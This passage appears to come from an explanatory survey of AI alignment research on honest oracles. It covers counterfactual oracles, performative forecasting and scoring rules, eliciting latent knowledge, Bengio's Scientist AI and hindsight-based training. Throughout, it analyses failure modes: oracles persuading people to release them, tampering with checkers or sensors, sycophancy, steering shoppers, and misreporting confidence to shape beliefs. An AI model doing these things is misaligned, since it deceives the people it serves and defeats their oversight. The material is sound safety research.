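Many questions are about facts that reading the answer won't change. The bearing in the used car is worn or sound whatever the owner believes, so the counterfactual answer is also the true one, and his hopes don't affect the reward. Checking the answers is difficult, because each time the system hid one, a mechanic who hadn't seen it would have to examine the car. If the mechanic can be wrong, the oracle learns to predict the mechanic's verdict.

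Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the automatic system records the result. Essays and advice usually have no such test.

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. His post, *Contest*, gives an example of how to get advice indirectly. Suppose people want to fund one of a million AI safety projects. They commit that, if an erasure occurs, they will fund two random teams for a year and then judge which did better. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. People still decide the score, but they have never read the oracle's answer, so it can't persuade them. Each score takes a year and a good deal of money. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual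 oracle used it to automate or speed up difficult human work. One entry asked it to predict which posts on a research forum would be the best over some future period if nobody saw the prediction.

When the answer does change the outcome, the usefulness of the counterfactual version depends on why someone asked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them prevent what is predicted. A forecast of what will happen if nobody is warned serves them well. (The same work proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.) But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer knows its premise is false. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to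 succeed, when her investors will see the answer too. The answer will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup gets, so the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world".

People must also not ask the same question again after an erasure. Suppose they ask a second oracle about the company with p = 6, and erasures occur 10% of the time. The second oracle answers 6. People read this answer 90% of the time, and the profit then becomes 7.8, so the first oracle's best answer is 0.9 · 7.8 + 0.1 · 6 = 7.62. The first oracle is now forecasting a world in which people probably read a forecast, which the design was supposed to exclude.

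### Objections and replies

The discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* raises several doubts about whether the design would work in a learning system. One is that early in training, when an oracle tries out answers more or less at random and people read most of them, it might produce a message that persuades them to release it. One participant replied that nothing in training pushes toward such messages and that the chance of hitting on one is infinitesimal. That reply is good for an elaborate escape plan but weaker for ordinary flattery, which a language model can pick up from human writing before it receives any reward. The design doesn't reward flattery, but only accuracy scores on hidden answers would train it away.

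Rare erasures also make learning slow, and the same critic worried that the zero rewards between them could mislead the system. According to the critic, Armstrong thought the zeros would at most slow learning. The formula supports Armstrong, because the zeros scale down every answer's average reward by the same factor and so don't change how the answers rank. But a single update can mislead the system, because a reward of zero is higher than any negative squared error. Another participant suggested skipping learning in episodes without an erasure, which avoids this problem.

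The critic concluded that the design amounts to training a model in a sandbox and then deploying it, which is hardly new. The reply came from Christiano's related idea of counterfactual oversight. Because the system can't predict which of its answers will be scored, the scored answers and the ones people read come from the same mix of questions, which isn't guaranteed for a model trained once on old data. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that a model trained on historical data might learn to predict either the real world or a counterfactual one. Random erasures help determine which one it learns to predict. In the company example, an oracle that had learned to answer 10.5 would be wrong by 4.5 every time its answer was hidden.

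Another objection is that after the oracle shuts down, a nearly identical system will probably face a similar question, so an oracle that wanted its successors to do well would still have a reason to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by assuming that the oracle cares only about the present episode. Participants in the discussion thought this assumption works for a system that considers only what its answer causes. It may fail for a system that reasons about what similar systems would choose and acts as if choosing for all of them. As with MONA, confining the reward to one episode doesn't ensure that the trained system will care only about that episode.

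The approach also depends on the automatic checker. One participant described it as "a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence. The best-scoring answer might tamper with the checker so that it always reports a match, and people can't look for this because nobody may read a hidden answer. The entrant who proposed predicting forum posts saw a version of this problem, in which the oracle could produce text that attacks the machine learning model comparing the predicted posts with the real ones. A checker that subtracts one number from another gives the oracle much less to attack, which is a reason to prefer numerical questions.

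A stranger objection in the contest thread applies even if the oracle has no bad incentive. Suppose people ask for the message they would write to themselves a week later. If a hostile AI takes over during the week after an erasure, the most accurate forecast of that message is whatever the hostile AI would write, and people read that forecast in the ordinary case, when there is no erasure. If they chain these questions to relay messages from further ahead, the hostile AI could be one that takes over decades later. Commenters accepted that a single step is a fair concern, but suggested that people who had experienced an erasure should be able to gain enough power to prevent the next step. The objector agreed that chains can be broken if users of a week-long oracle stop using oracles for a week after each erasure. Because erasures are rare, users could insure themselves cheaply against the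 loss. Another reader noted that the hostile AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to influence a different one.

The scenario is remote, but the same thing could happen with an ordinary question. If people ask what an advertiser would write, an honest oracle will reproduce the advertiser's manipulation.

### Answers from a short list

The companion design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the oracle can say. It must choose its answer from a list that people have checked for dangerous messages, in the extreme case just yes or no. People read every answer, and the reward can depend on anything that happens up to the end of the episode. To learn which stock will do best next week, they could list the companies and pay

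R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer then earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

This oracle can handle questions whose answers can't be tested automatically. For the AI safety projects, people would fund both the team it names and a random one, then reward the oracle if they judged its team the better of the two after a year. The judges know which team the oracle chose, so this reward is a form of approval. The oracle gains if its choice biases them toward that team, though it has very little text with which to influence them.

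Short answers can still be self-fulfilling, since naming a stock may raise its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle says nothing is still the best after it answers. They consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers rules out long, elaborate manipulation, but the incentive to please remains. If the man with the knocking car asks whether the noise is normal and then rates the reply, a one-word answer is enough to please him.

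Short answers that are safe separately can be as dangerous as a long answer when combined. If a safe message is at most 5 bits long and a question has 1,024 possible answers, people might ask two oracles for 5 bits each. To avoid this danger, they have to check and reward the first answer before they ask for the second.

### When a scoring rule can make honesty pay

Later research tries to keep the forecasts public and change how they are scored. Oesterheld and colleagues first show that the bank is a typical case. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true belief gets the best expected score), they construct a world in which the only self-fulfilling forecast is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-fulfilling unless it lies at the edge of the range. In their simulations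 with a quadratic rule, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

In the bank example, lowering the forecast from 10% to 9% adds only about 0.00004 to the first term of the expected error, because that term is a square. It takes about 0.003 off the second term, because fewer depositors panic and the outcome becomes more predictable. A small departure from honesty therefore removes much more error than it adds.

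For questions with two outcomes, they prove that a well-chosen rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, provided there is some limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. An example of such a rule pays

S(p, y) = e^(k(1−p)) · (1/k + p − y)

where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. With k = 10, the best forecast for the bank is 6.3%, and the actual chance of a run is then 8.8%. With k = 100 the gap shrinks to about 0.4 percentage points, close to the fixed point at 10%. However, the mirror image of this rule, which swaps the roles of run and no run, leads to a forecast just above 90%. Both rules produce nearly honest forecasts, and the designer's choice between them decides whether the bank probably survives. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

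They also consider training that doesn't reward influence. If developers repeatedly retrain a forecaster on the results of its last published forecast, without giving it credit for changing those results, it ends up at or near a fixed point. In the company example, the forecasts would go from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and on toward 10.5. The forecaster reaches the same number as one that steers its readers, but it had no incentive to look for outcomes that are easy to predict. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model with audits.

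Suppose many people will catch Covid-19 unless officials order social distancing, and officials order it whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Then no forecast of that chance can be right, because a high one prevents the infections and a low one lets them happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a conditional forecast solves this problem. "Many infections without distancing, few with it" stays true whoever reads it, as long as the forecast affects infections only through the officials' decision.

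But the usual scoring rules still don't make the correct conditional forecast optimal, because the forecaster can influence which measure the officials choose and so which of its forecasts gets scored. As one remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the actual distribution of outcomes. For squared error, this keeps the first term, (p − f(p))², and drops the reward for making the outcome predictable. One outcome isn't enough to estimate that square, but with two independent outcomes under the same forecast, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) has the right average. This could work for patients who all receive the same prognosis, but not for a bank run, which provides only one outcome.

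*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition instead. Two forecasters predict the results of each available action, and each is rewarded for being more accurate than the other. Steering people toward an action with predictable results makes the task easier for both, so neither gains an advantage. The paper proves that a decision maker can then get honest conditional forecasts and take the best action, and that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. In a toy experiment, models trained this way did not learn to steer outcomes, even in settings that encouraged it.

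Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, which is why they ask, and objects only to letting the oracle choose among several self-fulfilling answers. Suppose that announcing a 10% chance of success for the founder's startup would make the chance 10%, and announcing 90% would make it 90%. An oracle that picks one of these is deciding her company's future on grounds that were not in her question. Heitzig would have it follow a rule set in advance and report the smallest set of values that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. For a simple question about a probability, under a mild assumption, this set is the range from the value with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated asking would reach. The same construction for the company with p = 6 gives a range from 6 to 10.5, if investors react to a range as they would to some number within it. The range contains both the counterfactual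 oracle's answer and the self-fulfilling one, but an investor who wants a single number has to choose it herself.

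## Training on answers people believe to be true: latent knowledge and Scientist AI

The counterfactual oracle needs an automatic system that can establish the fact without anyone reading the oracle's answer. No such system exists for most questions, so developers who want to reward accuracy ask people to write down the right answers. The score then measures agreement with what those people believed.

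### What a machine can check

Rewards can be tied most directly to accuracy in mathematics and programming. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from the axioms and the earlier lines. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares its output with the expected one. In both cases a program checks the answer instead of a person, so reassuring or persuasive wording doesn't increase the reward.

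| Question | Checker | What a pass settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this theorem follow from the axioms? | Proof checker | The formal statement | Whether that statement is what the asker meant |
| Does this program sort lists? | Unit tests | The inputs tested | All other inputs |
| Will it rain here tomorrow? | A rain gauge, a day later | The amount in the gauge | Whether the gauge works |
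| Did my brother mean to hurt me? | None | | |
| Should I take the job abroad? | None | | |

The gap in the second row matters in practice. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, correctness hardly improved. People also write the tests and translate questions into formal language, so their mistakes can still affect the reward.

The last two questions have no checker. Nobody can measure an intention directly, and the value of a decision depends on what would have happened otherwise and on what the asker cares about. A developer can still train a system on questions that have reliable answers and hope that it answers the others the same way.

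### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why that hope may fail. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. At its core, a predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the system carries out the plan with the best-looking result. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

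To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that the thief would interfere. That information is therefore somewhere in its internal calculations, even though the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the system to report such information. The obvious method is to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train the reporter on scenes that people can label with confidence, then ask it about scenes that people can't judge.

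Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video.

| Scene | Where the diamond is | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
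|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Vault | Vault | Vault | Vault |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Gone | Vault | Gone | Vault |

Training uses scenes like the first three. Let h(v) be the label a person gives after seeing the video and plan v, and let t(z) be the direct translation of the predictor's internal state z. The training loss for a reporter that gives answer a is the average of

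ℓ(a, h(v))

where ℓ is zero when the answer matches the label and positive when it doesn't. The human simulator answers h(v), so its loss is zero by construction. The direct translator answers t(z), and its loss is also zero as long as the person and the predictor are both right. The loss then gives no reason to prefer either reporter, and adding more scenes of the same kind doesn't change that.

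When people make labeling mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator, which is the one we want. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training scenes because a fake deceived them, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 980.

### Beliefs without approval

The training in this example did not reward approval. The labeler watched a video and never saw the reporter's answer, so the answer could not affect the score by influencing her. By Everitt and colleagues' test, the reporter therefore has no control incentive over her. Yet the human simulator has learned to calculate what a person would believe, and it reports that belief when asked about the diamond.

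Suppose a system learns about engine noises from labels that car owners wrote after listening to recordings. A human simulator would tell the man with the knocking car that the noise is normal, because an owner would think so. A sycophantic chatbot would give him the same answer, but the human simulator isn't rewarded for pleasing him.

An incentive to control beliefs returns when another part of the system acts on the reporter's answers. In the vault, the planner looks for plans after which the reporter will say that the diamond is safe. With a human simulator, the chain is

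plan → predicted video → simulated person's belief → reporter's answer → choice of plan

A plan that fools the camera scores as well as one that stops the thief. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the developers are then again encouraging the system to tamper with its sensors. A research assistant would face the same incentive if it chose which documents to show its asker and relied on such a reporter to decide whether he was well informed.

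### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues propose training methods and look for any plausible case in which each one fails. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the scene herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and sees nothing wrong. The direct translator would then match the operator's label, but a reporter that simulates the observer would not.

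But a third reporter also gets it right by simulating an ideal observer who has ordinary human concepts and checks all hundred weaknesses. It fails only later, when the system finds an attack based on physics that no human understands. Giving the labelers AI assistants helps them understand more, but the same problem returns if the predictor has learned something that even the assisted labelers haven't.

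As the other remedy, developers could penalize reporters for relying on the later stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor computes that the thief takes the diamond before it computes whether the video will reveal the theft. A direct translator can therefore answer from the earlier stages, while a human simulator needs the finished video.

In the counterexample, a careful thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The penalty rewards this shortcut, so the reporter outputs that the diamond is safe before it is settled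 whether the thief will take it.

These counterexamples show only that each method can fail. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case. They consider it plausible that honest translation is the most natural thing for a network to learn. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Results since 2021

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the tie between the two reporters as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI answers questions about weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check answers about these measurements, but nobody measured the sunshine. In the causal diagram, no arrow runs from the sunshine to the training score, because developers can't give feedback that depends directly on something they don't observe.

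They prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem covers any method that doesn't distinguish between systems that perform optimally on the training objective under every change of conditions. One such system reports its own best estimate of the sunshine, and another reports what the evaluation process would count as true. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't cover methods that inspect the network's internal calculations, such as the penalty on late-stage information.

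Some evidence suggests that models can recover the truth from faulty labels. In a 2023 experiment by Burns and colleagues, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of the weaker model's mistakes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' middle layers could still usually recover the right answer. Those models had learned when to give right and wrong answers, which may have made the right ones easier to find than in the model on which Wen and colleagues' probe failed.

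A newer approach tells the model how reliable its evaluator is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether a user's answers to one-digit additions were correct. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. Each prompt included a label describing how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who could not be swayed.

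| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The improvement came from six of the nine training runs with correct labels. In the other three, the model stayed about as sycophantic as before. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased ones. Its answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

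The arithmetic result is encouraging but doesn't test the hard part of ELK. Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing, so the model had already been rewarded for honesty under the stricter labels. In the vault, no evaluator can reward the reporter for noticing a perfect fake. Describing a better evaluator to the model also leads it to simulate one. The simulation gives the direct translator's answer only if the imagined evaluator knows everything the model knows.

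### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, takes a different approach to the same problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would model the world without trying to change it, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue the idea. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, training a model to please people trains it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, which leads to sycophancy and unintended goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and they want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

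Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most detailed account. Their Predictor takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training pushes this toward

P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give y after starting from a broad set of hypotheses and updating on x and the training data D. The training loss is zero only if Q equals this probability for every question.

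The data distinguish facts from claims. Direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a statement that a particular source made at a particular time. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is flat is recorded as the true statement that the page made this claim. The system must also treat the truth of each claim as a separate unknown with its own probability.

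The car shows what this changes. Suppose 80% of engines that knock when cold have a fault, and owners call the noise normal in 70% of the faulty cars and 90% of the sound ones. Altogether, owners call it normal in

0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 74%

of cases, so a system that imitates owners will usually say that the noise is normal. The probability of a fault after an owner has said so is

0.8 · 0.7 / 0.74 ≈ 76%

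Scientist AI should give the first figure when someone asks what owners say and the second when someone asks about the engine. The owner's opinion counts only as weak evidence.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training will favour facts over patterns of speech because facts explain more, though they call this an assumption to be tested. For example, if a drug has a certain side effect, that one fact accounts for reports from many patients, doctors and journals, whereas a system that lacks that fact has to explain each report separately.

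### Why the Predictor should have no stake in its reader

During training, the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and is not rewarded for what happens after people read its answers. Later events can enter the data for a future version, but the version whose answers influenced those events is not rewarded for them. By the path test, this training gives the Predictor no incentive to control the reader. When several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses among them using rules that people can inspect.

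Another program, the guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The system as a whole therefore does take its effect on readers into account, but openly and only to decide what to withhold.

A Predictor could still become dangerous by accident if it consistently underestimated the harm its answers would do. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this:

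P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

They group possible Predictors by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

To show why R might be tiny, they imagine the Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence.

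The proof takes only a few lines, and the result depends on its conditions:

- Dangerous Predictors must be rare at every level of loss, and training must not make them much more common.
- Even an ideal Predictor behind the guardrail must keep the total risk acceptable, although many individually harmless answers could add up to something harmful.
- Nobody may have chosen the data or the starting hypotheses in order to steer the outcome.

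Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse or isolated honest mistakes, so it gives little assurance that a particular answer is right.

### Does the human simulator return?

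Removing the incentive to influence readers doesn't determine which reporter the system learns. The vault's reporter also learned from fixed labels and had no incentive to influence the labeler, yet it could still become a human simulator. Scientist AI's Predictor might likewise learn to treat "the engine has a fault" as a claim about the engine, or as something closer to "a careful person would conclude that the engine has a fault".

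Bengio and colleagues reply that a meaning other than the ordinary one would make the whole collection harder to explain, because the same words have to fit measurements, proofs, translations, contradictions and the claims of many different people. Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar argument, that developers could favour the direct translator by penalizing complicated reporters. In their counterexample, the predictor's model of the world can grow indefinitely while a person's way of thinking stays the same size, so translating the model into human terms may eventually be more complicated than simulating a human. The facts in LawZero's data help because some measurements and proofs contradict what people would have guessed, but they don't help with a perfect fake that no measurement has ever exposed.

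A human simulator would also make the estimate of R and C less reliable. The calculation for the mental-health chatbot treats 10,000 errors as separate accidents, but a Predictor that shared human blind spots could make all of them by following one rule. Data full of human opinions might make that rule easy to learn, in which case C could be very large.

Friedl and colleagues state that their theorem applies to Scientist AI, even though it isn't an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved ELK. The Predictor has to state the intermediate claims behind its more considered estimates and give them probabilities that are consistent with each other, so people can inspect any reasoning it can put into words. Knowledge it can't express in language may stay hidden. Bengio and colleagues argue that safety doesn't require uncovering all of it, because a hidden goal would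 still have to produce a long series of coordinated errors. The two papers are compatible, since Friedl and colleagues rule out certainty and Bengio and colleagues claim only a probability under assumptions. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a system may withhold what it knows but won't lie. That is true only if its statements of fact mean what readers take them to mean.

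The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that sorts facts from claims must do, but they don't provide a finished one, and they haven't verified that current training methods can give the Predictor the abilities of today's language models. The Predictor would also be expensive to build because their design doesn't start from an existing language model. As a cheaper first test, they suggest retraining an existing model on the sorted data to see whether it becomes more accurate and safer.

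Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with Bengio, reports critics' concerns that the approach will prove less solid in practice and may arrive too late, because leading AI systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio answers doubts about its usefulness by arguing that the same honest predictor can become the core of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 safety argument doesn't yet establish this, because it covers only the Predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to other work.

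## Rewarding what the asker ends up knowing

Training pushes Scientist AI's Predictor toward the right probability, and its score is the same whether or not anybody understands the answer. The man with the knocking car may read "a 76% chance of a fault" and conclude that his engine is in 76% condition, in which case the correct answer hasn't helped him. A developer who wants to prevent this can score the asker instead of the text. After the asker reads the answer, the developer tests what he now believes about the car or sees what he decides to do, and bases the score on how well that fits the facts, ignoring his opinion of the answer.

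### A choice between two scores

A reader-independent score S(a, F) compares the answer a with the fact F and gives the system no control incentive over the asker. But suppose the answer is that the big-end bearing has excessive clearance. A mechanic understands this and the owner doesn't, yet the score is the same for both, so training doesn't favor wording that the owner can follow.

A reader-dependent score S(b, F) uses b, the asker's belief after reading:

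answer → asker's belief → score ← fact

The system now has a control incentive over the asker's belief, as it would under any score that measures understanding. Such a score must vary with what he believes, so the system's answer can affect its reward by changing his belief.

One reply is that a fixed format is enough. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, commonly works this way. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) defines accuracy relative to a fixed program, called a reader, that extracts the answer from a reply:

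accuracy = q · u

Here q is the share of replies from which the program can extract an answer, and u is the share of those answers that are correct. If q is 60% and u is 90%, accuracy is 54%, although a program with looser rules might find more correct answers in the same replies. A fixed format raises q. A line such as "Fault: 76% likely" makes the answer easy for a person to find, but they may still not know whether they can drive home.

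The other reply is to score the answer with a fixed model of a typical reader. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) built one for science news in *KnowledgeGain*. Their measure is the share of questions a reader answers correctly after reading, minus the share before. They first tried it on 30 undergraduates and 30 research topics, with six questions per topic, and did not let the students look back at the text. Median scores before reading were below 20%. The median gain was about 60 percentage points for news articles and about 50 for paper abstracts, and students gained much less from posts on X.

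A language model told to act like a student was a poor substitute for these readers because it was far too accurate and never answered "I don't know". Soós and colleagues gave it five reader types drawn from the human study, made it answer from a short memory note instead of the article, and had it state a probability for every option, including not knowing. Its answers then matched the students' fairly well for news and abstracts, but it still answered too accurately before reading, and it chose "I don't know" too often after reading the posts. The researchers used it to rank and filter generated articles, and in a second human study, people answered more questions correctly with the selected articles than with a strong baseline.

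The reply partly succeeds because this score does not depend on how the answer affects a real asker's mind. A developer could even give the simulator a profile of the asker from before the answer, so that the score reflects the gaps in that asker's knowledge. Unlike rewarding measured understanding, rewarding predicted understanding need not create a control incentive over the real asker. But as with Christiano's Arthur, the procedure then searches for the text with the best effect on a modelled mind. If the simulator already contains a fact, an article that only hints at it may get credit for teaching it.

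### When the incentive is benign

A teacher has a control incentive over what her pupils believe, and few people object. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, rewarded a model in much the same way. In their example, a doctor reads a note the model has written about a patient and then estimates how likely each diagnosis is. The reward is

R = log f(x, z)_y

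where f(x, z)_y is the probability that the reader of text z gives to y, the true answer to question x. Suppose the evidence supports Condition A with 60% probability and Condition B with 40%. A note that leaves the doctor at 60% and 40% earns 0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4 = −0.67 on average. A note that leaves her 99% sure of A earns −1.85. The reward therefore favours text that conveys the right amount of doubt. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, became much better calibrated after this training than models trained for factual accuracy, and was about as accurate.

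Band and colleagues assume that the text doesn't affect the answer to the later question. The patient has the same illness whatever the note contains, but a forecast of a bank run would break the assumption because it could help cause the run. When the assumption holds, the system does best on the tested question by giving the reader the belief that the evidence supports, which is also what she wants.

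However, the reward depends on what the asker believes, not on whether the system's statements are true. Suppose she distrusts the system and moves only halfway from 50% to any probability it states. To leave her at the correct 60%, the system has to state 70%. If she notices the exaggeration and starts moving only a quarter of the way, it has to state 90%. She ends up with the right belief each time, but only because the system misreports its own confidence.

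### Ten tested questions

The incentive is also only as good as the test. Suppose the owner wants to know which of thirty parts of his car are sound. The developer always tests him on the same ten, because they are easy to inspect, and rewards the system for each one he gets right. On this car all ten are sound, but eight of the other twenty, including the bearing, are faulty.

In this example, the asker remembers 90% of a list of thirty parts and 98% of a list of ten, and guesses with even odds about anything he has forgotten or was never told. If the system tells him only that the whole car is sound, he remembers that perfectly.

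| Answer | Right on the ten tested parts | Right on all thirty | Right on ten parts drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| True list of all thirty parts | 9.5 | 28.5 | 9.5 |
| True list of the ten tested parts | 9.9 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| "The whole car is sound" | 10 | 22 | 7.3 |

The short list scores higher than the full one because it leaves out whatever the developer doesn't test. The false reassurance scores highest, because one simple rule is easier to remember than ten separate facts and the test doesn't cover anything the rule gets wrong. Training on many owners would teach a system which parts usually count, even if it never saw the test. If the developer waits a week before testing, the system can also raise its score by keeping the owner's mind on those ten parts, for instance by telling him that a friend's worries about the bearing are a distraction.

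Drawing the questions at random from the whole list, after the system has answered, makes an answer that covers the full list score highest again. This works well when a full list exists, as it does for the parts of a car. For most questions, nobody can list everything the asker might need to know, and the system's score doesn't drop if it leaves him wrong about something the list omits. Soós and colleagues likewise say their measure covers a fixed set of questions, not scientific understanding in general.

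### Waiting for the outcome

Scoring decisions avoids some of this, because someone who buys the wrong television will find out even if nobody wrote a question about it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot sees the prices and eight features of each of three products, while the shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask about it. In training, a larger model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and then picked which of two conversations it preferred. It did this straight after the conversation in ordinary training, but with hindsight it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

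The researchers separately scored the shopper's outcome, which they called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18. True utility was still +0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, though its simulations were less accurate.

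Two hundred people then used chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, in ten shopping scenarios with requirements that the researchers had assigned.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

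People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome, so their immediate ratings did not reflect the large difference in the quality of the advice. Hindsight training reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, it lowered the score from 0.685 to 0.667, while ordinary training raised it to 0.700.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight removes the chatbot's reason to raise false hopes, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. That is right about any given product, but the MONA paper's objection still applies, because the chatbot influences the shopper's decision, which determines the outcome she sees.

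People in the study who bought nothing received no further information. Suppose training ratings worked the same way, and a buyer gave 5 for a suitable television and 1 for an unsuitable one, while a shopper who left without buying gave 3.7. If the only television available has a 60% chance of being suitable, recommending it gets an average rating of 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4, so the chatbot gets a higher rating by talking her out of buying it. Yet on the utility scale the purchase would have been worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 to her. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues learned a similar strategy. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals all the relevant information and would expose this behavior, but a real shopper seldom learns much about the television she didn't buy.

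They also prove that comparisons made with hindsight approach the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead. After N steps, the difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

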